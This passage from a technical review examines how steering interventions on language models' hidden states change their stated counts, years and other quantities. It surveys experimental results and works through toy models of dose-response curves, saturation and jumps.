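Their error measure is the number of characters by which a predicted line break misses the correct width, allowing for the length of the next word. It could also be used to measure the effect of an intervention. Raising the represented count by 10 throughout a line should make the model break the line about 10 characters early, and raising it by 20 should double the shift. Averaging the shifts over many lines would give a response curve in characters.

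### Counting records with and without written reasoning

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied a task in which models output the count, unlike the task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They scattered records such as "Seoul received a score of 86" through long essays and asked models how many records there were. When models answered immediately, the median accuracy over 12 groups of models in 1,000-token passages fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Models that first wrote out their reasoning, usually by listing the records, did much better.

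Shan and colleagues ran the interventions on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens. They copied states only between runs of the same kind, never from a run with written reasoning into one without it. In the table, a trial is a success if the model's answer, either the next record or the total, matched the one implied by the copied state.

| Edit | Written reasoning | Output | Qwen | Gemma |
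|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item k copied into item k − 1 | Yes | Next record named | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Item k copied into item k + 1 | Yes | Next record named | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Answer state copied at the last layer | No | Stated total | 23 of 24 | 26 of 26 |
| Answer state copied at the last layer | Yes | Stated total | 39 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

In the first two rows, the model was listing ten records without numbering them. The researchers copied the hidden states for a whole item at one layer, 19 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma. Copying the sixth item's states into the fifth usually made the model skip the sixth record and name the seventh, and copying in the other direction usually made it repeat a record. When they put an item's own states back as a control, the model almost never skipped or repeated a record.

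So transplanting a difference of one moved the model's place in the list by one. The experiment doesn't show whether the final count changed, because it measured only which records came next. The researchers stopped each run after 96 tokens, and all the Qwen runs reached that limit.

The final count would have helped show whether the model counts the items in its written list or relies on an internal counter, which the transplant moved forward by one. After skipping one of ten records, the model should answer 9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the copied states also contain the record itself, so the model may look for the record that comes after the sixth one in the passage without using a number. Copying only the last token or the last four tokens of the item worked less well than copying the whole item.

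Copying the state just before the answer from one prompt to another did shift the stated total by the full difference between the prompts' totals in nearly every case. The totals differed by one, three or five, and the model answered without written reasoning. However, the success rates in the table are for the last layer, where copying the state is almost the same as copying the answer. The researchers note that this doesn't separate a count from the numeral that expresses it.

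They also tried to shift the count along a linear direction. Without written reasoning, a linear probe could predict how many records the model had processed, with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma. They took ten three-record prompts that the model had answered correctly and shifted the states at the last record by one standard deviation along the direction of a similar probe. This shift equals nearly three records on the probe's scale, so if the answer had changed proportionally, it would have gone from 3 to about 6, or to about 0 in the other direction.

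Gemma's answers never changed. In Qwen, the upward push had its largest effect at layers 19 and 21, where it changed seven answers in total, six of them from 3 to 2. Random pushes also made Qwen undercount.

The edit may have failed more because of where it was made than because of how the model represents counts. When Qwen and Gemma answer without written reasoning, their attention at the answer is spread over all the records. If they combine evidence from every record, changing the position stored at the last record might not change the total.

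### Steering counts of objects in pictures

Models that handle both images and text often count objects poorly. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tested whether they hold the correct count internally even when they give the wrong answer. The researchers made four sets of simple pictures with one to nine objects and trained probes on four models. Probes that treated each count as a separate category recovered the true count well, but a probe that predicted it as a single number did badly, especially in later layers.

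They ran the intervention only on the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. For a picture with true count y and stated count ŷ, they took the probe's weight vectors for the two counts and moved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt from one towards the other:

h' = h + α · (‖h‖/√D) · (w_y − w_ŷ)/‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

On the pictures with varied colours and shapes, shifts of moderate strength raised accuracy from about 27% to nearly 46%. On two of the other sets, accuracy rose by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Stronger shifts reduced these gains and eventually took accuracy below its original level. Shifts in random directions made little difference at low strengths and increasingly reduced accuracy at higher ones.

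Even the smallest shifts were fairly large. This model's hidden states have 896 dimensions, so the weakest setting, α = 5, moves a state by about 17% of its length. At α = 30 the shift is as long as the state, and at the maximum of 65 it is more than twice as long.

The edit pushes the model's answer toward the correct count, so the accuracy curve does not show that the stated count rises with the dose. If a picture contains seven objects and the model answers 5, the edit favours 7 over 5. A stronger push favours 7 even more, but there is no reason to expect 8 or 9. If the model had answered 9, the same procedure would push the count down. A rise in accuracy therefore mixes upward and downward corrections, and a fall could come from answers that are too high, too low or not numbers. The researchers also supplied the correct count, as Chen and colleagues supplied the true locations of cities.

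When the model already counts correctly, the two weight vectors are the same, so their difference is zero and the formula gives no direction to push in. But accuracy fell below its original level, which couldn't have happened if the researchers had left those pictures alone. They must have edited some of them in a way the formula doesn't define. This affects the comparison with random directions, because edits to correct answers can lower accuracy but can't raise it. It would be fairer to compare the two kinds of push only on pictures the model counted wrongly.

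### The expected count at three doses

*AROMA* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to plotting a count against the strength of the edit. The edit multiplies the output of one attention head in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which carries information from the image to the text. The effect is measured as the change in the model's expected count over the numbers from 0 to 15. Halving the head's output lowered the expected count for 91.3% of 300 pictures, and increasing it by half raised the expected count for 90.7%. For 88.7% of the pictures, the expected count was lowest with the output halved, higher with it unchanged, and highest with it increased, compared with about 17% if the order were random. On new pictures, editing six of the seven candidate heads could move the expected count in both directions.

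This is good evidence of a monotonic response, but three doses can't distinguish a straight line from a curve or a step.

Zhang tested proportionality more directly with small edits inside a four-dimensional part of the head's output. For each of 160 pictures, the gradient g of the expected count μ predicts the effect of an edit Δh:

μ(h + Δh) − μ(h) ≈ g · Δh

The correlation between predicted and observed changes fell from 0.994 at a strength of 0.05 to 0.977 at 0.10 and 0.937 at 0.20, and the errors in the predicted size of the changes grew as well. The orderly response to the smallest edits is unsurprising, as it was with Cacioli's small pushes. The decline is more informative because it shows that the slope at the starting point predicts the changes less accurately as the edit grows.

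Steering the output to a particular number worked better when the direction could change between steps. For 112 pictures that the model had counted wrongly, Zhang repeatedly calculated which small step would most raise the correct number's score relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong number. Within 20 steps, 81.3% of the answers became correct. Steps of the same lengths in the original direction corrected only 15.2%, and straight steering also fell short on some of the paths between ages. Because the search follows the gradient of the answer's own score, its success shows that changes to this head can move the output to a chosen number, but it is weaker evidence that the head normally holds the count.

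## What the shape of a response curve reveals

Edits to hidden states produce jumps in some of these experiments and smooth changes in others.

| Quantity | Dose | Output measured | Shape found | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Step length | Stated year | Stepped, mostly in order | Heinzerling and Inui |
| Population | Step length | Stated number | Stepped, in order | Heinzerling and Inui |
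| Location of a city | Steps along a probe's gradient | Accuracy of the country named | Collapses one way, hardly changes the other | Chen and colleagues |
| Bearing of a taxi's destination | Target bearing | Direction of the route | Follows the target, with a median error of 18 degrees | Beckmann and colleagues |
| Release year | Activation of one neuron | Probability of the decade's digit | Decade changes for three works | Gurnee and Tegmark |
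| Release year | Target year | Probability of each year | Favours the target on average, flat from layer 20 | Modell |
| Age | Position on a path | Probability of each age | Ordered on a curved path, jumps on a straight one | Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Mean of a list | Position on a path | Mean and spread of the prediction | Mean rises, spread grows on a straight path | *The Shape of Beliefs* |
| Sum | Neurons for one digit | Stated sum | Often only that digit changes | Baeumel and colleagues |
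| Size of a number in a comparison | Step length | Change in probability | Monotonic at early layers, flat at late ones | Cacioli |
| Characters in a line | Target count | Probability of a line break | Switches between the two decisions | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Number of records | One step in each direction | Stated total | Flat in Gemma | Shan and colleagues |
| Objects in a picture | Strength of one attention head | Expected count | Monotonic for 89% of pictures | Zhang |
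| Verb bias | Target value | Preference for the "to" version | Slope reverses when the targets do | Zhou and colleagues |

None of these studies establishes that the output changes in proportion to the size of the shift over a wide range, although the taxi's heading comes fairly close. The clearest steps appear where the experimenters recorded a single stated answer, while the smoother curves mostly come from probabilities and averages. The choice of which output to measure can produce this difference by itself.

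### A simplified final layer

Suppose that an edit acts directly on the scores from which a model chooses its answer. Each candidate answer y starts with a score b_y and gains s_y for every unit of dose α. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p_y = e^(b_y + αs_y) / Σ_k e^(b_k + αs_k)

Each probability then changes at the rate p_y(s_y − s̄), where s̄ is the average rate weighted by probability, so the expected answer E changes at the rate

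dE/dα = Σ y·p_y(s_y − s̄) = Cov(y, s_y)

This covariance is positive when larger answers tend to gain score faster than smaller ones. If s_y rises with y throughout, the covariance can't be negative, whatever the probabilities are, so the expected answer never reverses direction. The edit therefore only has to favour the answers in the right order to produce a monotonic response, and such a response gives little information about the distances between the answers.

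A proportional response requires the covariance to stay constant. If s_y = cy, each extra year adds the same amount to s_y and the covariance is c·Var(y), so the expected answer moves faster when the model's distribution over years is wider. A small push moves the expected birth year 100 times as far when the standard deviation is 10 years as when it is 1. The curve is straight only while the variance stays constant, as it does for an ideal normal distribution.

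Heinzerling and Inui chose entities from the top tenth of a popularity ranking, and a model is probably quite certain about many of them. A simple experiment would be to make the same edit for less famous people. The model's output may change more smoothly for them, even if it represents everyone's birth year in the same way.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what determines the rates when the direction is the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts. In their simplified model, which has only a linear map between the hidden state and the scores, the rate is

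s_y = (average log p_y in group 1) − (average log p_y in group 2)

apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. If the answer 1950 typically has a probability of 0.10 in prompts about people born late and 0.001 in prompts about people born early, its rate is log 100, or 4.6. An experimenter could therefore estimate b_y and s_y from unedited runs and predict the whole response curve before making an edit. The gap between the predicted and measured curves would show how much the intermediate layers contribute. It may be large for edits in the middle of a model. In the experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the tokens that dominated at high doses generally had the most extreme rates only when the edit was at the final layer.

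### Small steps and large jumps

The most likely answer is the candidate with the highest score. Plotted against α, each candidate's score is a straight line, so the most likely answer follows whichever line is highest. Take an invented model with four candidate birth years, 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, whose rates s are 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the starting scores b are 0, −1, −3 and −6, the four lines are

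0,  α − 1,  2α − 3,  3α − 6

The second line overtakes the first at α = 1, the third overtakes the second at α = 2, and the fourth overtakes the third at α = 3, so each year is the most likely answer over some range of α.

If the rates stay the same but the starting scores are 0, −4, −5 and −6, the score for 1930 reaches the score for 1900 at α = 2, when the scores for 1910 and 1920 are still below zero. The answer therefore jumps from 1900 to 1930. The probability of 1910 never exceeds 6%, and that of 1920 never exceeds 16%.

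| α | Most likely, first model | Expected, first model | Most likely, second model | Expected, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1900 | 1905.2 | 1900 | 1900.9 |
| 1.5 | 1910 | 1911.2 | 1900 | 1907.1 |
| 2.5 | 1920 | 1918.8 | 1930 | 1923.4 |
| 3.5 | 1930 | 1924.8 | 1930 | 1928.8 |

The edit changes the scores identically in both models, so the jump comes entirely from the starting scores. A middle candidate can score highest only if its starting score, plotted against s, lies above the straight line between its neighbours' starting scores. In the second model, the line from 0 to −6 passes through −2 and −4, but the middle candidates start below it, at −4 and −5.

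Shifting a representation along a direction that orders the years perfectly can still change the model's answer in small steps for one person and by decades at once for another. One explanation that Heinzerling and Inui suggest for the jumps in Zittau's population is that some numbers are very common in the training data. Such a number would start with a high score and remain the highest-scoring answer over a wide range of shift sizes.

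### What the intermediate layers add

This illustration leaves out the layers between the edit and the scores, which can bend the lines. If the lines were straight, a candidate that lost the lead would never regain it, because the candidate that overtook it would have a higher rate. But as the dose rose along the fourth component, the answer for Karl Popper's birth year went from 1980 to 1984 and back to 1980.

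Intermediate layers can also create steps that have nothing to do with quantities. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's hidden state after the first layer and moved it in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in another. At 50 evenly spaced points, they measured how far the final hidden state had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, when the prompts called for different continuations, the final hidden state stayed nearly constant around each end of the line and jumped in between. When the prompts were very similar, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost evenly.

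The researchers call the flat areas stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while randomly initialised models gave nearly straight curves. The models were small by current standards, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

A single jump in a birth year is therefore weak evidence that a model stores years in categories, since the output might jump between almost any two unrelated prompts. A series of jumps at regular intervals would be stronger evidence. If a model stored each decade separately, shifting a person's birth year from 1905 to 1985 should cross about eight boundaries, whereas Janiak and colleagues usually seemed to cross only one between dissimilar prompts.

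The shape of the curve also depends on the layer at which the change is made. When Janiak and colleagues made the change after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a noticeable jump. A comparison between two quantities should use the same layer for both, or one curve may be smoother only because its change was made at a later layer.

### Smooth averages of stepped curves

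Averaging can hide jumps in individual answers. Suppose a model gives the birth years of 100 people, and each answer jumps up by 50 years at a single dose, with these doses spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each increase of 0.01 in the dose then changes one more answer, which raises the average by half a year. The average curve is nearly a straight line with a slope of 50 years per unit of dose.

More generally, if every answer jumps by J and F(α) is the share of people whose answers have jumped by dose α, the average change is

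J·F(α)

The average curve shows how the point at which the output jumps varies between people. It would look smooth even if later layers treated each person's birth year as one of two categories.

This explanation could apply to the average curves that Heinzerling and Inui plot for 100 entities, particularly because the individual series for Popper and Zittau are stepped. The standard deviation bands in their plots provide a partial check. In the invented example, the standard deviation reaches 25 years at the halfway point, when half of the answers have moved by 50 years and half haven't moved. If every answer had moved by exactly 25 years, it would be zero. But a wide band could also mean that the answers shift smoothly at different rates for different people. A histogram of the individual changes at one dose would distinguish smooth shifts from jumps, because single jumps of equal size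 would produce two separate clusters.

Janiak and colleagues plot the median curve and also find the steepest slope of each individual curve, then take the median of those slopes. They point out that a change in where the jumps occur could make the median curve look sharper but would not affect this second measure.

### Why a response levels off

The softmax is the simplest cause of saturation, because a probability close to 1 can barely rise. The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts that when an edit targets a group of related tokens, their average probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends. Most of their experiments on eleven models showed roughly this shape.

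To test whether the softmax is causing a probability curve to flatten, an experimenter can plot the difference between the two leading candidates' scores before the softmax. If the difference keeps rising in a straight line where the probability is flat, the softmax is causing the flattening, so the flattening isn't evidence of how the model represents the quantity.

The model also rescales its last hidden state before calculating the scores, so the scores themselves can level off. Take a hidden state of length 1 and a perpendicular push of length α. After rescaling the total back to length 1, the component along the push is

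α / √(1 + α²)

The value is 0.45 for a push of 0.5, 0.71 for 1, 0.89 for 2 and 0.97 for 4. Doubling the push from 2 to 4 raises the value less than a third as much as doubling it from 0.5 to 1.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that adding the direction at every token of the prompt makes the scores approach fixed values as the dose grows, and that these values depend on the direction but not on the prompt. Each later layer rescales its input, which limits how much it can add, while the added vector keeps growing until it dominates the sum. Many experiments on quantities change the representations of only a few tokens, such as those in a town's name. Rescaling then limits how much the name can affect other tokens, but the rest of the prompt can still influence the answer.

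One way to test whether rescaling causes a plateau is to apply the same large dose to different prompts. If it does, and the edit covers every token, the scores for all the candidates should converge across prompts. The dose can also be measured as an angle. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the hidden state towards the chosen direction while keeping its length constant. A perpendicular push of 10 times the state's length turns it by 84.3 degrees, and a push of 100 times turns it by 89.4 degrees, so a long plateau between those doses would cover only about five degrees of rotation.

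A response also stops changing when it reaches the end of the range of possible answers. In the invented models above, nothing can overtake 1930. Zittau's population stopped rising at 7.5 billion, about the population of the world, which looks like such a limit. If a limit is the cause, entities with different starting values should level off at the same answer, even when they are shifted along different directions. Changing the range is a stronger test. If a prompt ends in "19", the answer can't pass 1999, but removing those digits should let it go higher.

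Thresholds cause saturation in comparisons and other tasks that require a decision. A larger original gap between the quantities should therefore require a larger dose to flip the answer. None of the other causes predicts this relationship.

The last cause is a hidden state unlike any that the model normally produces. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on a behavioural trait in OLMo-2-7B. At a dose of 30, the measured response was 0.995, but only 23% of the outputs were coherent. At 43, the response was about zero and 1% of the outputs were coherent. A curve fitted through all the doses put the halfway point of the response at 37, in the middle of this collapse. The curve suggested that the model needed a larger dose as an agent than in chat, although the measured responses crossed the halfway level at a smaller one. Pinto excluded the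 case from the main results.

Experiments on quantities should therefore record the share of valid answers at each dose, and shouldn't fit a curve beyond the point where that share collapses. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far outputs were from normal ones, which is a more sensitive check because a model can give a valid number even when its output probabilities are very unusual. They also studied a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, where the problem was directly visible. When they moved the network's internal state in a straight line from one car position to another, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. When they followed a path through normal states instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

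*PersonaManifold* (2026) gives a way to predict this problem, though for personas rather than quantities. It measures the distance between two hidden states both in a straight line and along a path through observed states. If the two distances are nearly equal, a straight edit stays close to observed states. If the path through observed states is much longer, the straight line crosses regions with no observed states, and the model behaves incoherently there.

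### Why a response stays flat

Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a measure based on sampled answers can look constant while the underlying probabilities change. Experimenters should therefore check the probabilities as well as the stated answer before looking for a cause inside the model.

The edit may also be too small to leave a stable region. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated hidden states at an early layer, the second by default, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, and the angle needed for a substantial one depended on the direction. They built some directions from pairs of prompts that differed in a single concept, such as gender, and then tested mixtures of two such directions. They modelled the response as a function of

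w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the amounts of the push along the two directions and the weights w reflect how sensitive the model is to each. If p is 2, a mixture works as well as a single direction, once the weights are taken into account. If p is higher, a mixture has to go further. For these concept directions, p was about 2.3 across six models, compared with about 2 for random directions and principal components. The difference is real but small. With equal weights and a p of 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone.

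The value of p could help test whether a model is specially sensitive to the direction that a probe finds for a quantity. If p is close to 2 when an experimenter mixes that direction with others, the model may not be specially sensitive to it. The concepts in the study included languages, sentiment and verb tenses but no numeric quantities, so it is unclear what value of p a birth-year direction would give.

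If larger shifts and finer measures still show no effect, the model may not use the direction. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, many concepts share directions at the final token, so the shape a probe finds for one concept can belong to another. Activation patching can test this. If replacing the whole hidden state changes the answer as expected but an edit along the direction doesn't, the state matters but the direction is wrong or incomplete.

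If replacing the whole state has no effect either, the information may already have moved to other tokens, as it probably had when Modell edited titles in late layers. If so, the same edit should work at an earlier layer. In Modell's experiment, blocking later tokens from attending to the title should also make little difference after layer 20 but a large difference before layer 10. Late-layer edits in number comparisons could produce flat response curves for a similar reason.

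Later layers can also compensate for an edit. Heinzerling and Inui used five-layer edits to counteract this, and these worked better than the eleven-layer edits of earlier studies. To detect compensation, an experimenter can measure the hidden state's component along the direction after every layer. If the component returns towards its original value, later layers are removing the edit. They could also cancel its effect through other directions, so a stronger test is to hold the outputs of the later attention modules and MLPs at their unedited values, one layer at a time. If the answer starts to change when one layer is held constant, that layer was compensating.

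Holding layers constant can disrupt the path through which the edit normally affects the answer, so a negative result from this test is weak evidence. A positive result is harder to explain in other ways.

### Why one slope isn't enough

Pinto argues that a single ratio can't identify what differs between two response curves, although researchers often compare curves by their slopes or by the ratio of their effects at one dose. The experiments applied the same directions to the same models in ordinary chats and as agents with tools. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, the effect was larger in the agent setting at some doses and smaller at others. For one trait in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio of the two effects fell from 10.05 to 0.84 as the dose rose.

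Which of the two invented models above seems more responsive also depends on the dose, even though the edit changes the scores at identical rates in both. At a dose of 1, the expected birth year moves 4.5 years in the first model and 2.2 years in the second, so the second seems about half as responsive. At a dose of 3, the changes are 18.9 and 26.9 years, so the second seems about 1.4 times as responsive.

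Pinto compares the doses at which each curve reaches half of its full effect. This midpoint shows where the curve lies, but its units depend on the model, so ratios of midpoints are safer than differences for comparing models. The midpoint fell from 2,320 in chats to 1,434 in the agent setting for Gemma-3-12B, and from 33.0 to 20.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The differences are 886 and 12.4, but in both models the agent midpoint was about 62% of the chat midpoint.

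Even a midpoint can't replace the full curve. In three of the five cases, the gap between the two curves at a quarter of the full effect differed from the gap at three quarters, so the curves were not just shifted copies of each other. For quantities, a similar comparison would record the doses needed to move an answer by 10, 20 and 40 years. If the response is proportional, these doses should be in the ratio 1:2:4 in every prompt, but a single slope can't show whether they are.

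Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory of steering strength gives a reason to begin such a test with small doses. They show that, near zero, the damage to the model's general predictions grows with the square of the dose, so halving a small dose should cut the damage to a quarter while reducing the intended effect by only about half. But a straight line at small doses proves little, so the test has to continue until the curve bends or the answers stop being valid.

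### Setting a quantity to a chosen value

The verb-bias experiment is a practical example of a dose in the quantity's own units. Zhou and colleagues took 2,200 vectors from Llama 2 13B, reduced each to 50 principal components and put the components on a common scale. They then fitted a regression with weights β to predict verb bias, which runs from 0 to 1. To move a vector z to a target bias y*, they added

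Δz = (g(y*) − η̂)β / ‖β‖²

Here η̂ is the regression's current estimate, and g converts a bias between 0 and 1 to the regression's scale. They limited the edit to the five components with the largest weights, though using only one or all 50 made no significant difference. They then converted the result back to a full vector and added it to the model's hidden state.

The function g affects which steps count as equal. If g is the log-odds, log(y/(1 − y)), a common choice for such regressions, moving the bias from 0.8 to 0.9 takes a step twice as long as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6. A response proportional to the target bias would then not be proportional to step length. The experimenter has to choose the scale before the test, because almost any smooth monotonic curve could count as proportional on some scale.

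Zhou and colleagues reversed the verbs' biases. This covers a range of targets because the 22 verbs start with different values, but the verbs also differ in other ways. A denser test would give each verb nine targets, from 0.1 to 0.9, and plot a separate curve for each verb. This would also guard against a weakness of the regression, which has 50 components but is fitted to only 22 distinct biases.

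The unedited vectors also provide a benchmark for the size of the response. Suppose the model's preference for the "to" version differs by 0.03 between two verbs whose biases naturally differ by 0.1. If later layers use the edited value as they use the natural one, an edit of 0.1 should also change the preference by 0.03, and reversing every bias should reverse the sign of the slope without changing its steepness.
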